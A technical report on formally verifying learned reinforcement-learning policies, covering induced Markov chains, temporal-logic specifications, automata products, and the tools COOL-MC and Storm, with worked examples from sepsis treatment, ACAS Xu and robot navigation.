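# Formal verification of learned policies in Markov decision processes with finite, countable and continuous state spaces

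## What is being verified when a policy is verified

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a system meets a stated requirement. In reinforcement learning, the system is a policy, a rule for choosing actions that a training algorithm learns by trial and error, guided by reward. The requirement might be that a delivery robot reaches its charging station and never enters the stairwell. A policy trained to earn high reward can still break the requirement, so the proof has to be done separately, after training. The proof also needs a model of the robot's environment, because a policy that is safe on a dry floor may be dangerous on a wet one.

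### The model and the policy

The usual model is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, a starting state or a probability distribution over starting states, and, for every state s and action a, the probability P(s′ | s, a) that the next state is s′. That probability depends only on the current state and action. For training, each step also has a reward, a number that measures how desirable the step was.

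A policy π gives, for each state s, the probability π(a | s) of taking action a. It is deterministic if it puts probability 1 on a single action in every state, and stochastic otherwise. In current practice, π is usually a neural network whose weights stay fixed during verification. Most methods also assume that the policy is memoryless, meaning that its choice depends only on the current state. Gross (2026) points out in *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* that a modeller can satisfy this assumption even when decisions depend on history by including the relevant history in the state, though this adds states and transitions.

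The quantity that training tries to raise is the value function. The value of a state s under π is the expected discounted sum of future rewards from there:

V^π(s) = E_π[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | start in s ]

The value of a state is the expected sum of discounted rewards from that state onward, where the discount factor γ (0 ≤ γ < 1) makes later rewards count for less. Equivalently, it is the expected reward of the next step plus γ times the expected value of the state that follows (the Bellman equation). Neither form includes a requirement that the policy must satisfy.

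An MDP by itself has no single probability of collision, because it leaves every choice of action open. Fixing the policy closes all of them. Multiply the chance of each action by the chance of each outcome, then add up over the actions:

Pr(a, s′ | s) = π(a | s) · P(s′ | s, a)

P_π(s′ | s) = Σₐ π(a | s) · P(s′ | s, a)

The left side of the last line contains no action. It describes the induced Markov chain, a process that moves from state to state by chance alone. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross and Spieker, 2024) gives a small example in which the action "up" leads from position A to position B with probability 0.2, and the policy picks "up" in A with probability 0.3. This contributes 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 to the chain's probability of moving from A to B. Any proof about a policy's behaviour is a proof about this chain. The central quantity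 is the satisfaction probability, which is the probability that a run of the chain meets the requirement.

In the sepsis model that Gross analysed, fixing the policy reduces a range of survival probabilities to a single value. The model has 717 states and 25 actions (combinations of intravenous fluid and blood-pressure drugs), and its transition probabilities come from about 17,000 intensive-care records. The probability of survival ranges from 0.633 to 0.8751 over all possible policies, and is 0.8751 under one trained network. Fixing that network as the policy left the number of states unchanged but reduced the number of transitions from 112,821 in the MDP to 35,045 in the resulting Markov chain.

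The definition of the policy has to include how actions are chosen from the network's output. A network that outputs action probabilities can act by sampling from them or by always taking the most likely action. These two methods produce different Markov chains, so a proof about one does not cover a deployment that uses the other. Gross and Spieker checked both methods with the same weights in a game where a climber dodges falling objects. The probability of ever colliding was 0.0 when the policy always took the most likely action and 1.0 when it sampled.

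### Three kinds of state space

*Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Contro and colleagues, 2026) gives a single definition of an MDP that covers finite, countably infinite and continuous state spaces. The definitions carry over well from one kind of state space to another, but the methods of proof mostly do not.

A robot on a 10-by-10 grid has 100 states. One can assign each state an unknown, the probability of meeting the requirement from that state, and solve the resulting equations. Adding a moving obstacle raises the count to 10,000, and adding a second raises it to a million, so a finite state space can become too large for any computer to enumerate. It is still finite, so a proof can in principle check the states one by one.

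In a queue without a length limit, the state is the number of customers waiting, so the states can be listed as 0, 1, 2 and so on without end. Checking the first million lengths leaves infinitely many unchecked. A proof therefore has to cover all lengths in one argument, for instance by using a function of the queue length that falls on average at each step (a supermartingale certificate). The queue can also behave in a way that a finite chain cannot. Every infinite run of a finite chain visits some state infinitely often, but if customers arrive faster than the server can deal with them, the queue can grow for ever and visit each length only finitely often.

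The position and speed of a vehicle are real numbers, and even an infinite list cannot contain all the speeds between two given values. Where the motion is noisy, any exact next position typically has probability zero, so P has to give the probability of landing in a set, such as the positions between 10 and 11 metres from the kerb, and sums over states become integrals. Storing position and speed as 32-bit numbers makes the state space finite, but with up to 2⁶⁴ combinations, about 18 billion billion, it is still too large to check one state at a time.

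### One decision or a whole run

People call a policy "verified" after either of two different checks. A step-wise, or open-loop, check establishes whether the network picks a forbidden action for any input in a given region, without considering the environment. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) gives the example of a robot with an obstacle straight ahead, where the network must not choose "forward" for any sensor reading within a stated error. A closed-loop check examines whole runs of the network in its environment, where each action determines the next input.

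A policy can pass the step-wise check and fail the closed-loop one. Suppose a car travels towards a wall at 20 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared. Its policy holds the speed until the wall is 10 metres away, then brakes fully. The policy satisfies the step-wise rule "within 10 metres of a wall, choose full braking" at every speed. But stopping from 20 metres per second takes 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 metres, so the car hits the wall at about 17 metres per second.

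The same gap appears in ACAS Xu, a system that issues turn advisories to unmanned aircraft to avoid collisions. An early prototype compressed its large lookup table into 45 neural networks. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that all 42 networks it tested never advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) then analysed the closed loop, assuming perfect sensors, instant obedience to each advisory and an intruder that flies straight. Even with these favourable assumptions, the search usually took less than a minute to find encounters that end with the aircraft within 500 feet of each other horizontally and with no vertical separation. In one of them, the aircraft is already moving away from the intruder's line of flight when the advisories steer it back into the intruder's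 path.

A policy can fail a step-wise check without being dangerous. Katz and colleagues tested whether "clear of conflict" could score as the worst advisory when the intruder is distant and much slower, and found such inputs for 35 networks. This behaviour was judged acceptable on review, because the networks are biased towards repeating their previous advisory. A check over a region of inputs may also fail at points that no actual run reaches.

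Tools for the step-wise question do not extend directly to the closed loop. The tools available when Ivanov, Weimer and Alur wrote *Verisig* (2018) handled piecewise-linear constraints, which do not capture the controlled system's nonlinear physics. Marzari and colleagues still describe step-wise methods as the most mature class and report that closed-loop verification lacks standard benchmarks. So when someone offers a verified policy, it helps to ask early which check they ran. The rest of this report covers closed-loop methods.

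### What a verification can return

The most informative result is an exact satisfaction probability, such as the 0.8751 for the sepsis policy. It is exact for the model, up to numerical error, but reflects any errors in the model.

Often the exact probability takes too much computation, and only a sound bound is feasible. If the probability of a crash is at most 0.02, the true value could be anywhere from zero to 0.02. A bound can also be correct but too loose to be useful. In a grid world with two moving obstacles, Gross and Spieker computed the maximum probability of a collision within 100 steps over all policies and got 1.0. This is a valid upper bound for the trained policy, whose own collision probability was 0.84.

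An almost-sure proof establishes that the satisfaction probability is 1. This is slightly weaker than proving that no run can fail. For example, a fair coin tossed forever eventually shows heads with probability 1, although an endless sequence of tails is possible. The proof also does not bound the time to satisfaction, so a robot that almost surely reaches its goal may take a very long time to get there. Almost-sure proofs are useful because they are sometimes possible in infinite state spaces where computing the exact probability is infeasible.

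If the model is available only as a simulator, verification usually gives a confidence guarantee, which is a bound that holds except with a stated small probability over the random samples. For example, after 299 independent runs without a failure, we can claim with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below 1%, because a policy that fails at least 1% of the time would pass all 299 runs with probability less than 5%.

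A counterexample shows that the requirement fails. For "never enter the hazard", one possible run into the hazard is enough, but for "enter the hazard with probability at most 1%", the counterexample must be a set of such runs with total probability above 1%.

A verification result can also be "unknown", which includes running out of time or memory and is evidence neither for nor against the policy. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes scoring rules that give 10 points for a correct "holds" or "violated", none for a timeout or "unknown", and minus 150 for a wrong answer. When tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must produce a valid counterexample. The competition's problems are step-wise, but penalizing wrong answers more heavily than "unknown" is sensible for policies too, because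 an "unknown" loses the user some time, whereas a false proof may end up in a safety case.

### Why high average reward is not a verdict

The trained policy with the 0.84 probability of collision earned an average reward of 6,194 in training. Each step without a collision earned 100, so the average corresponds to about 62 collision-free steps per episode. A reader can't tell from the average reward alone whether the policy is safe.

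A reward and a requirement can rank policies differently. Suppose a robot earns 1 for reaching its goal and nothing otherwise, with a discount factor of γ = 0.99. A short route along the edge of a pit takes 10 steps but ends in the pit one time in twenty, so its value is 0.95 × 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.86. A detour of 30 steps that never fails has value 0.99³⁰, or about 0.74. Training that works perfectly will therefore choose the short route, although the detour is safer. A large enough penalty for falling into the pit would reverse the ranking, but the average reward does not show whether the designer chose one. For some reward schemes, the optimal policy provably maximises the probability of satisfying the requirement. Abate and colleagues observe that this guarantee applies to the optimal policy, which training may not find.

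The other part is that failures can be rare. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) trained a simulated humanoid for 300,000 episodes to stand, after which it fell about once in 110,000 episodes. A test of 1,000 episodes would show no falls about 99 times in 100. They note that showing a failure rate below ε by plain random testing takes at least 1/ε episodes, so a limit of one crash in 100 million miles requires at least 100 million miles of driving.

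Bak and Tran compared random simulation with closed-loop analysis on ACAS Xu, using batches of 1.5 million simulations. For encounters in which the vertical separation shrinks over time, a hundred batches produced about seven collisions in total, so most batches would have shown none. The own aircraft flew no faster than 343 feet per second in any of those collisions, but the closed-loop analysis found a collision at 964 feet per second. Simulation can support a confidence guarantee, but an average reward alone does not provide one. For a guarantee, the tester must fix the requirement, draw the runs independently from the intended starting distribution, and state the bound together with its chance of error.

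The whole task, in order:

1. Fix the policy, including the rule that turns network outputs into actions.
2. Write down the MDP, or obtain a simulator that samples from it.
3. State the requirement in a formal language (usually a temporal logic, which software can translate into an automaton) and label the states to which it refers.
4. Combine policy and MDP into the induced Markov chain.
5. Decide which verdict would be good enough, and choose a method that fits the state space and can deliver it.
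6. Run the method, then check the result: the arithmetic, the checker, and the match between the model and the world.

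## Writing the requirement so that a machine can check it

A person can understand "reach the charging station and never enter the stairwell", but a program needs labels that mark which states count as the charging station and the stairwell. It also needs a formula that specifies exactly which runs meet the requirement. The formula is written in a temporal logic, a language for statements about how a run unfolds over time.

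### Labels and formulas for whole runs

A label, or atomic proposition, is a named statement that is true or false in each state, such as door_open. The modeller supplies a labelling function L, where L(s) is the set of labels that hold in state s. In a continuous state space, a label usually marks a region, such as all positions within 0.3 metres of the top step. A run s₀, s₁, s₂, … produces a sequence of label sets L(s₀), L(s₁), L(s₂), …, and whether the run satisfies the formula depends only on this sequence.

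Linear temporal logic (LTL) builds formulas from labels using "not" (¬), "and" (∧) and two temporal operators. X φ means that φ holds at the next step. φ U ψ ("until") means that ψ holds at some step and φ holds at every step before it. Most formulas in practice use the abbreviations F φ ("eventually"), which stands for true U φ, and G φ ("always"), which stands for ¬F ¬φ. The rule that the light must be on whenever the door is open becomes G(door_open → light_on).

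With b for the charging base, h for the stairwell, a for a pick-up point and e for a parking zone, the usual requirements look like this:

| Requirement | Formula | Plain reading | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reachability | F b | The robot reaches the base at some step | guarantee |
| Safety | G ¬h | The robot never enters the stairwell | safety |
| Reach-avoid | ¬h U b | It reaches the base and stays out of the stairwell until then | guarantee |
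| Reach-avoid for ever | F b ∧ G ¬h | It reaches the base and never enters the stairwell, before or after | obligation |
| Recurrence | GF b | It returns to the base again and again, without end | recurrence |
| Persistence | FG e | From some step on, it stays in the parking zone | persistence |
| Reactivity | GF a → GF b | If it visits the pick-up point infinitely often, it also visits the base infinitely often | reactivity |

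The last column comes from *A Hierarchy of Temporal Properties* (Manna and Pnueli, 1990), which sorts properties by how often something good has to happen: always (safety), at least once (guarantee), infinitely often (recurrence), or at every step from some point on (persistence). Combining safety and guarantee properties with "and", "or" and "not" gives the obligation class. Combining recurrence and persistence properties in the same way gives the reactivity class, which contains every omega-regular property, meaning every property of infinite runs that a finite automaton can recognise. The omega-regular properties include slightly more than LTL can express. For example, "b holds at every even-numbered step" is omega-regular, but no LTL formula expresses it.

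The class of a formula determines what a finite run can show about it. A finite run can refute a safety property and can confirm a guarantee property, but it can do neither for GF b. The class also affects the proof method. Manna and Pnueli describe proving safety with an invariant, which holds at the start and is preserved by every step, and proving that something eventually happens with a function that measures the remaining distance to it. Reach-avoid needs both methods because it splits into (¬h W b) ∧ F b. The first half is a safety property because W ("weak until") does not require b ever to happen.

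Most requirements belong to the lower classes of the hierarchy. *Exploring the temporal hierarchy of Manna & Pnueli*, part of the manual for the Spot automata library, classifies a standard collection of 55 specification patterns and finds 37 safety properties and 12 recurrence properties. Only two patterns need the full reactivity class.

### Adding a probability and a deadline

An LTL formula is either true or false for a single run. A policy in a random environment produces many different runs, so the requirement also needs a probability. Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) adds one with the operator `P`. In the notation of PRISM, a program that computes satisfaction probabilities, `P>=0.99 [ G z<10 ]` is true in a state if, starting from that state, z always stays below 10 with probability at least 0.99. If `P=?` replaces `P>=0.99`, PRISM computes the probability itself.

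A P formula is a statement about a state, so it can be part of a larger formula. PRISM's lecture slides give the example send → P≥0.95 [ true U≤10 deliver ], which means that if a message is sent, it arrives within 10 steps with probability at least 0.95. PCTL allows only one temporal operator directly inside each P, which rules out P≥0.99 [ F b ∧ G ¬h ]. Splitting that formula into P≥0.99 [ F b ] and P≥0.99 [ G ¬h ] weakens it, because 1% of runs may miss the base while a different 1% enter the stairwell, so both conditions are guaranteed to hold together with probability of only 0.98. PRISM avoids this problem by accepting whole LTL formulas inside P.

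PRISM's *The P operator* documents two details that can change the meaning of a check. On an MDP, a threshold formula is true only if every possible policy meets the bound, so the user has to check a single trained policy on its induced Markov chain. The formula F "error1" & "error2" means that both errors occur at the same step. To check whether each error occurs at some time, the user has to write (F "error1") & (F "error2").

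The modeller then has to choose between an almost-sure requirement (P≥1) and a lower threshold, and between an infinite horizon and a deadline. The two choices affect each other. Suppose a robot has a 1 in 10,000 chance of slipping into the stairwell at every step, whatever it does. It stays safe for 1,000 steps with probability about 0.90, but the probability that it satisfies G ¬h over an infinite run is 0. Training can't change this, so a bounded requirement such as P≥0.9 [ G≤1000 ¬h ] makes more sense for this robot. By contrast, an almost-sure requirement suits a goal that the robot can keep attempting until it succeeds.

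A longer deadline can make a requirement slower to check. RWTH Aachen's *Advanced model checking* gives a time bound for checking a PCTL formula on a finite chain that is polynomial in the size of the chain and linear in the formula's length and its largest step limit. If the deadline is instead encoded in an automaton, the automaton has to count steps, so "b within 10 steps" needs 13 states, of which 11 are for counting, one is for success and one is for failure.

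### From the formula to an automaton

"Never enter the stairwell" is a condition on single states, but "reach the base and never enter the stairwell" also depends on what has already happened. An automaton stores the part of the past that matters. A deterministic Streett automaton has a finite set of states Q, a start state, a transition function δ that gives the next automaton state from the current one and the labels just read, and a list of Streett pairs (A, B) of subsets of Q. It accepts a run if, for every pair, the run visits A only finitely often or B infinitely often. Each pair therefore expresses the reactivity formula GF A → GF B. Manna and Pnueli showed that every property in the reactivity class is a conjunction of conditions of this form, which is why Streett pairs are enough for all of LTL.

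For a small formula, one can build the automaton by hand by asking after each step what remains to be met. Start with F b ∧ G ¬h:

1. If the labels contain neither b nor h, the whole formula remains. Call this state "waiting". It is also the start state.
2. If the labels contain b but not h, the first half is done and G ¬h remains. Call this state "reached". The automaton stays there as long as h does not appear.
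3. If the labels contain h, nothing can repair the run, even if b appears at the same step. Call this state "failed". The automaton never leaves it.

No other remainders can arise, so three states suffice. One Streett pair, with A = {waiting, failed} and B = ∅, expresses acceptance. Since no run can visit an empty set, the pair requires the run to visit "waiting" and "failed" only finitely often, so it must end up in "reached" and stay there.

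Software needs a method that works for any formula. *Deterministic Automata for the (F,G)-fragment of LTL* (2012) describes the traditional one, which first builds a nondeterministic automaton, where the same labels may lead to several possible next states. For FG e, such an automaton can guess at each step that the permanent stay in e has begun, and a run that guesses wrong is rejected. A second step, Safra's construction, removes the guessing by tracking all the guesses at once. If the guesses remained, the combination of chain and automaton would contain choices again and in general would not give the satisfaction probability directly.

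### The product, traced by hand

The product runs the induced Markov chain and the automaton side by side. Its states are pairs (s, q), it starts in (s₀, q₀), and its transition probabilities are

P⊗((s, q), (s′, q′)) = P_π(s′ | s) if q′ = δ(q, L(s)), and 0 otherwise.

The automaton adds no randomness. Each Streett pair (A, B) becomes (S × A, S × B), the sets of product states whose second component lies in A and B respectively. The probability that the original chain satisfies the formula equals the probability that the product satisfies these pairs (Abate, Giacobbe and colleagues, *Complete ω-Regular Supermartingale Certificates*, 2026). This holds for finite, countable and continuous state spaces.

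Take a robot with three positions: the hall (no label), the base (b) and the stairs (h). Under its policy, it stays in the hall with probability 0.5, moves to the base with probability 0.4 and falls onto the stairs with probability 0.1. From the base it always returns to the hall for the next delivery. From the stairs it cannot leave. One possible run goes:

| Step | Position | Automaton state | Labels read on leaving |
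|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | hall | waiting | none |
| 1 | base | waiting | b |
| 2 | hall | reached | none |
| 3 | stairs | reached | h |
| 4 and after | stairs | failed | h |

The first three moves have probability 0.4 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.04, both in the chain and in the product. The automaton lags by one step because it reads the label of the state the robot is leaving. Some tools read the label of the state being entered, which is equally valid provided they also read the label of the starting state. Otherwise a robot that starts in a hazard and leaves at once would pass.

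The hall appears twice in the trace, with different automaton states, because the robot has not yet visited the base the first time but has by the second. The run visits "failed" forever, so the automaton rejects it, as it does almost every run of this robot. Each trip out of the hall ends on the stairs with probability 0.1 / (0.4 + 0.1) = 0.2, and the trips never stop, so F b ∧ G ¬h has probability 0. The other reach-avoid formula, ¬h U b, has probability 0.8, because it places no constraint on what happens after the first visit to the base. It is enough for a user who wants one safe delivery, but a user who wants the robot to stay safe needs F b ∧ G ¬h.

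### How large the automaton can become

The product has at most |S| × |Q| states, so combining the 717-state sepsis model with the three-state automaton would give at most 2,151. The product is often smaller, because a program needs to build only the pairs that a run can reach. In the robot example, seven of the nine pairs are reachable.

In the worst case, a formula of length n needs exponentially many states in a nondeterministic automaton and doubly exponentially many in a deterministic one, as *On the Translation of Automata to Linear Temporal Logic* (2022) summarises. *From LTL and Limit-Deterministic Büchi Automata to Deterministic Parity Automata* (2017) gives a construction that stays within 2^(2^O(n)) states, and calls it asymptotically optimal. With O(n) replaced by n, this bound is 65,536 for n = 4 and about 4.3 billion for n = 5. *How Deterministic are Good-For-Games Automata?*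 (2017) shows that the doubly exponential growth remains when the acceptance condition uses Streett pairs, even for a property that is both a safety and a guarantee property.

Formulas that people write for robots rarely come near this. The eight that Abate and colleagues used in their grid-world experiment have automata with two to seven states and at most two Streett pairs. Spot can always produce the smallest deterministic automaton for formulas in the obligation class and the classes below it.

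Combining a long list of requirements into one automaton can make it very large, since joining ten three-state automata could give 3¹⁰ = 59,049 states. Checking the requirements one at a time avoids this. If each holds almost surely, they all do. If each has a failure probability of at most 0.001, the chance that any of ten fails is at most 0.01.

### What has to be in the state

The product is a Markov chain only if the current state determines the probabilities of the next one. A policy with memory breaks this condition. *Automated Verification Techniques for Probabilistic Systems* (Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues) gives an example in which a system can attempt a task by a safe or a risky procedure. The safe one succeeds with probability 0.3 and otherwise restarts, while the risky one succeeds with probability 0.5 and otherwise fails. The policy chooses the risky procedure with probability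 0.4 on the first attempt and always uses the safe one afterwards. The chance of success is therefore 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.38 on the first attempt and 0.3 on later ones, although the system is in the same state each time.

The solution is to add the policy's memory to the state. Here, one bit that records whether the first attempt is over is enough. In general, the policy has a set of memory values m, a rule for choosing an action based on (s, m), and a rule for updating m after each step. The states of the chain are then pairs (s, m), and the states of the product are triples (s, m, q). Forejt and colleagues also store the last action, which lets the modeller label actions and so state requirements such as "never brake fully twice in a row". For a recurrent network, the memory is a vector of real numbers that usually has too many possible values to enumerate, so simulation is often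 the practical option.

A policy that sees only part of the state does not necessarily need extra memory. If it acts on the current sensor reading alone, and the reading depends only on the current state, then the state still fixes the probability of each action:

π(a | s) = Σₒ O(o | s) · π(a | o)

where O(o | s) is the probability of reading o in state s. The chain must still run over the full states. Two corridors may look identical to the robot while one leads to the base and the other to the stairs, so a chain built over readings would give wrong probabilities. If the policy uses earlier readings too, for example the last four camera images, those are its memory and belong in the state.

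The automaton can be part of the policy's memory. Reinforcement learning for LTL tasks usually trains the policy on the product, so that the robot can behave differently before and after it reaches the base. The deployed robot must then run the automaton too, because the proof applies only to the policy combined with the automaton.

### How specifications go wrong

A proof covers the formula as written, including any slip in it. The formula therefore needs tests of its own.

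A robot that never leaves its starting position satisfies G ¬h. In Manna and Pnueli's classic example from computing, a system can obey the rule that two processes must never use a shared resource at the same time by never letting either of them use it. This fault can be detected by replacing the trained policy with one that does nothing and checking the formula again. If the idle policy passes, the formula is missing a progress requirement, such as F b or GF b. Manna and Pnueli suggest using the classes of their hierarchy as a checklist and asking, for each class, whether the system should have a property of that kind. An implication can have the same fault, since G(request → F answer) holds on every run without a request. Computing the probability of F request shows how often a run contains a request that must be answered.

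Labels can be too narrow. Suppose h marks the strip between 10.0 and 10.3 metres, and the robot moves 0.5 metres per step. It can go from 9.9 to 10.4 metres and cross the hazard without being in a state labelled h. Widening the label by the distance the robot can cover in one step and recomputing the probability can detect this. If the probability changes a lot, the verdict depends on the label's exact boundaries, and the runs responsible need a closer look. Errors that affect only a single boundary value are harder to notice. The PRISM manual explains G z<10 as "z never exceeds 10", but a run in which z equals 10 violates the formula and still fits that description. Testing the automaton on a few short handwritten runs, with values on each boundary and verdicts agreed in advance, will expose this kind of error.

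A requirement that something eventually happens can be true but useless if it has no deadline. Abate, Giacobbe and colleagues describe a gambler who starts with 1 dollar and wins or loses 1 dollar on each toss of a fair coin. The gambler falls into debt with probability 1, yet the expected number of tosses until then is infinite. About 16% of such gamblers have not yet fallen into debt after 100 tosses, and about 1.6% after 10,000. For a robot that has to reach its base, the test is to choose the longest acceptable time t and compare the probability of F≤t b with that of F b. The expected hitting time is also worth computing, though it can be finite even if a few waits are very long.

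## Finite state spaces: build the Markov chain and solve it

Once the model is finite and the policy and formula are fixed, software can compute the probability that the formula holds. The studies in this section use two programs, Storm and COOL-MC. Storm is an open-source model checker that computes this probability for a Markov chain or MDP. COOL-MC builds the Markov chain that a trained neural network induces, so that Storm can check it.

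Both programs read models in the PRISM language. A PRISM model declares the variables that make up a state and then lists commands. Each command has an action name, a condition on the current state, and the possible next states with their probabilities. A small robot looks like this:

```
mdp
module robot
  s : [0..3] init 0;  // 0 = s0, 1 = s1, 2 = goal, 3 = hole
  [fast] s=0 -> 0.9:(s'=1) + 0.1:(s'=3);
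  [slow] s=0 -> 0.5:(s'=1) + 0.5:(s'=0);
  [go]   s=1 -> 0.8:(s'=2) + 0.15:(s'=0) + 0.05:(s'=3);
  [end]  s>=2 -> (s'=s);
endmodule
label "goal" = s=2;
```

At s0, the fast action takes the robot to s1 with probability 0.9 and into a hole with probability 0.1. The slow action takes it to s1 with probability 0.5 and otherwise leaves it at s0. From s1, the robot reaches the goal with probability 0.8, slides back to s0 with probability 0.15 and falls into the hole with probability 0.05.

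### Building the chain from a trained network

COOL-MC builds only the part of the MDP that the policy can reach. Gross (2026), in *COOL-MC*, gives the procedure for a policy that picks one action in each state:

1. Start with the initial state.
2. Convert the state into the network's inputs, run the network and read off its action.
3. Look up that action in the model and add its successors to the chain, with their probabilities. Ignore the successors of all other actions.
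4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for every new successor, except where the formula is already decided.
5. When no new states remain, pass the chain to Storm.

Suppose the trained network picks "fast" at s0. COOL-MC adds s1 and the hole. From s1, it adds the goal and a transition back to s0, which is already in the chain. The construction then ends, and the chain contains no transitions of "slow".

The procedure runs the network on one input at a time and never analyses its weights, so it also works for deeper networks, though each state takes longer. Gross and Spieker contrast this with methods that encode the network as constraints, which scale poorly as layers and neurons are added. However, the procedure requires discrete states and actions, and it must run the network once for every reachable state.

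The proof depends on two details of step 2. The first is the conversion from model states to network inputs. The sepsis network takes 47 clinical measurements as input, but when Gross wrote all of them into the PRISM model, the files grew to several gigabytes and the model checkers ran out of memory. He therefore numbered the states instead, and COOL-MC looks up the 47 measurements for each number. If that lookup were wrong, the result would apply to a network acting on the wrong patients' data.

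When the network picks an action that the model does not allow, such as a repair that costs more than the remaining budget, COOL-MC substitutes the first allowed action in alphabetical order. The proof applies to the deployed policy only if the deployed system uses the same rule.

While building the chain, COOL-MC can also label each state with the action the policy takes there, so that formulas can refer to the policy's actions. In the sepsis model, the formula "no treatment until survival" has probability 0.2159, so about a fifth of patients survive without the policy ever giving them fluids or blood-pressure drugs.

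### Policies that sample their actions

An earlier version of COOL-MC handled stochastic policies by following only the most likely action in each state. This is fast, but the policy it verifies may not be the one anyone intends to deploy. Gross and Spieker extended the procedure to follow every action with positive probability and combine the resulting transitions using the formula for P_π. In their example, the policy at position A picks "up" with probability 0.3 and "down" with probability 0.7. "Up" leads to position C with probability 0.8 and "down" with probability 0.4, so the chain moves from A to C with probability 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.52.

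Networks of this kind usually give every action at least a tiny probability, so the policy can reach almost every state that the model allows. In all four of Gross and Spieker's checks, the sampled policy reached every state of the full MDP, so the construction removed only transitions. For the grid world with two moving obstacles, following the most likely action gave 625 states and took 1.5 seconds, while sampling gave 15,625 states and took 1,325 seconds. The collision probability was 0.84 either way. In the climbing game, switching from the most likely action to sampling raised the collision probability from 0.0 to 1.0 and the time from 146 to 1,313 seconds.

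Nearly all of that time goes into building the chain. Storm checked the full MDP of the climbing game, which doesn't require running the network, in 0.4 seconds. Checking the full MDP first can therefore save time when it fits in memory. If the worst possible policy fails with a probability below the limit, the trained policy passes too, and there is no need to run the network. This check would not have helped here, because the worst policy collides with probability 1.

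### Solving for the probability

Let x(s) be the probability of reaching the goal from state s. It is 1 at the goal and 0 in every state from which no path leads to the goal. For all other states,

x(s) = Σ P_π(s′ | s) · x(s′), summed over all next states s′.

The same equations handle "reach the goal and avoid the hazard until then" if x is also set to 0 in the hazard states. For the robot with the fast action they are

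x₀ = 0.9 · x₁

x₁ = 0.8 + 0.15 · x₀

Substituting the first equation into the second gives x₁ = 0.8 / 0.865 ≈ 0.925. The learned policy therefore reaches the goal from s0 with probability x₀ ≈ 0.832.

With the slow action, the first equation becomes x₀ = 0.5 · x₁ + 0.5 · x₀, which simplifies to x₀ = x₁ because the robot eventually reaches s1 with probability 1. Both values are then 0.8 / 0.85, or about 0.941. The robot has no other choice to make, so this is the maximum probability of reaching the goal, and Storm returns it for `Pmax=? [ F "goal" ]` on the full MDP. The learned policy's probability is about 11 percentage points lower.

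Reward can lead training to the worse of these two policies. Suppose the robot earns 1 on reaching the goal and nothing otherwise, and write v₀ and v₁ for the values of s0 and s1. The fast action gives v₀ = 0.9γ · v₁. The slow action gives v₀ = 0.5γ · v₁ + 0.5γ · v₀, and therefore v₀ = 0.5γ / (1 − 0.5γ) · v₁. The fast action has the higher value when

0.9 > 0.5 / (1 − 0.5γ), which means γ < 8/9.

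With γ = 0.8, the fast policy has value 0.630 and the slow one 0.580, so a perfect learner picks the fast policy even though it is less likely to reach the goal. Many training runs use γ = 0.99, at which the slow action has the higher value in this model. But the threshold above which the slow action is better depends on how quickly that action succeeds. If it succeeded with probability 0.05 at each step instead of 0.5, it would still reach the goal with probability 0.941, but the fast action would have the higher value even at γ = 0.99.

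A policy that is optimal for one requirement can also do badly on another, so each requirement needs its own query. In *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm*, Volk, Heck and colleagues (2026) computed the policy most likely to win a children's board game in which players must collect four kinds of fruit before a raven arrives. Its probability of winning is 0.6314. They then built the Markov chain induced by this policy and found that the probability of collecting all the cherries in time was 0.773, whereas a policy aimed at collecting the cherries achieves 0.912.

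For large chains, solvers usually replace substitution with value iteration. It sets x to 0 in every undecided state and then recomputes each x(s) from the previous values, round after round. After k rounds, x(s) is exactly the probability of reaching the goal within k steps, so k rounds also answer a query with deadline k:

| Deadline (steps) | Fast action | Slow action |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.720 | 0.400 |
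| 4 | 0.817 | 0.730 |
| 5 | 0.817 | 0.810 |
| 6 | 0.830 | 0.860 |
| none | 0.832 | 0.941 |

With up to five steps, the fast action is the safer choice. From six steps on, the slow one is.

### Reducing any LTL formula to reachability

A requirement such as GF b ("return to the base again and again") depends on what a run does forever, not on any single state it visits. It is still tractable for finite chains because, with probability 1, a run eventually enters a set of states that it can never leave and then visits every state in that set infinitely often. Such a set is called a bottom strongly connected component, "strongly connected" because each of its states can reach every other and "bottom" because no transition leads out.

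The solver works on the product of the induced chain and the formula's automaton:

1. Treat the product as a graph, with an arrow for every transition of positive probability.
2. Group together the states that can reach one another. Tarjan's algorithm does this in a single pass, in time proportional to the number of states and arrows.
3. Keep the groups that no arrow leaves.
4. Test each of these groups against every Streett pair (A, B). A group passes if it contains no state of A or at least one state of B.
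5. Mark the states of every group that passes all pairs as goal states, and solve the reachability equations.

If the delivery robot from the hall, base and stairs example parks at the base after its first delivery, it still leaves the hall for the base with probability 0.4 and for the stairs with probability 0.1. For F b ∧ G ¬h, the product has two sets that no run leaves, (base, reached) and (stairs, failed). The automaton's only pair has A = {waiting, failed} and an empty B, so only the first set passes. A run ends in that set with probability 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8. When the robot kept making deliveries, (stairs, failed) was the only set that no run left, so the probability was 0.

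Larger sets work in the same way. Suppose a robot at a junction enters an eastern loop with probability 0.7 or a western loop with probability 0.3, and then stays in that loop forever. The requirement is GF a → GF b, where a marks a pick-up point and b marks the base. The eastern loop contains both places and satisfies the requirement, while the western loop contains only a pick-up point and violates it, so the requirement holds with probability 0.7. If the western loop contained neither place, it would also satisfy the requirement, and the probability would be 1.

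This test depends only on which arrows exist, not on the probabilities inside a loop. The same is true whenever the answer is exactly 0 or 1, so a solver can establish an almost-sure result from the graph alone, without rounding. In the climbing game, a collision probability of exactly 1 means a collision stays possible from every state the sampled policy can reach before colliding.

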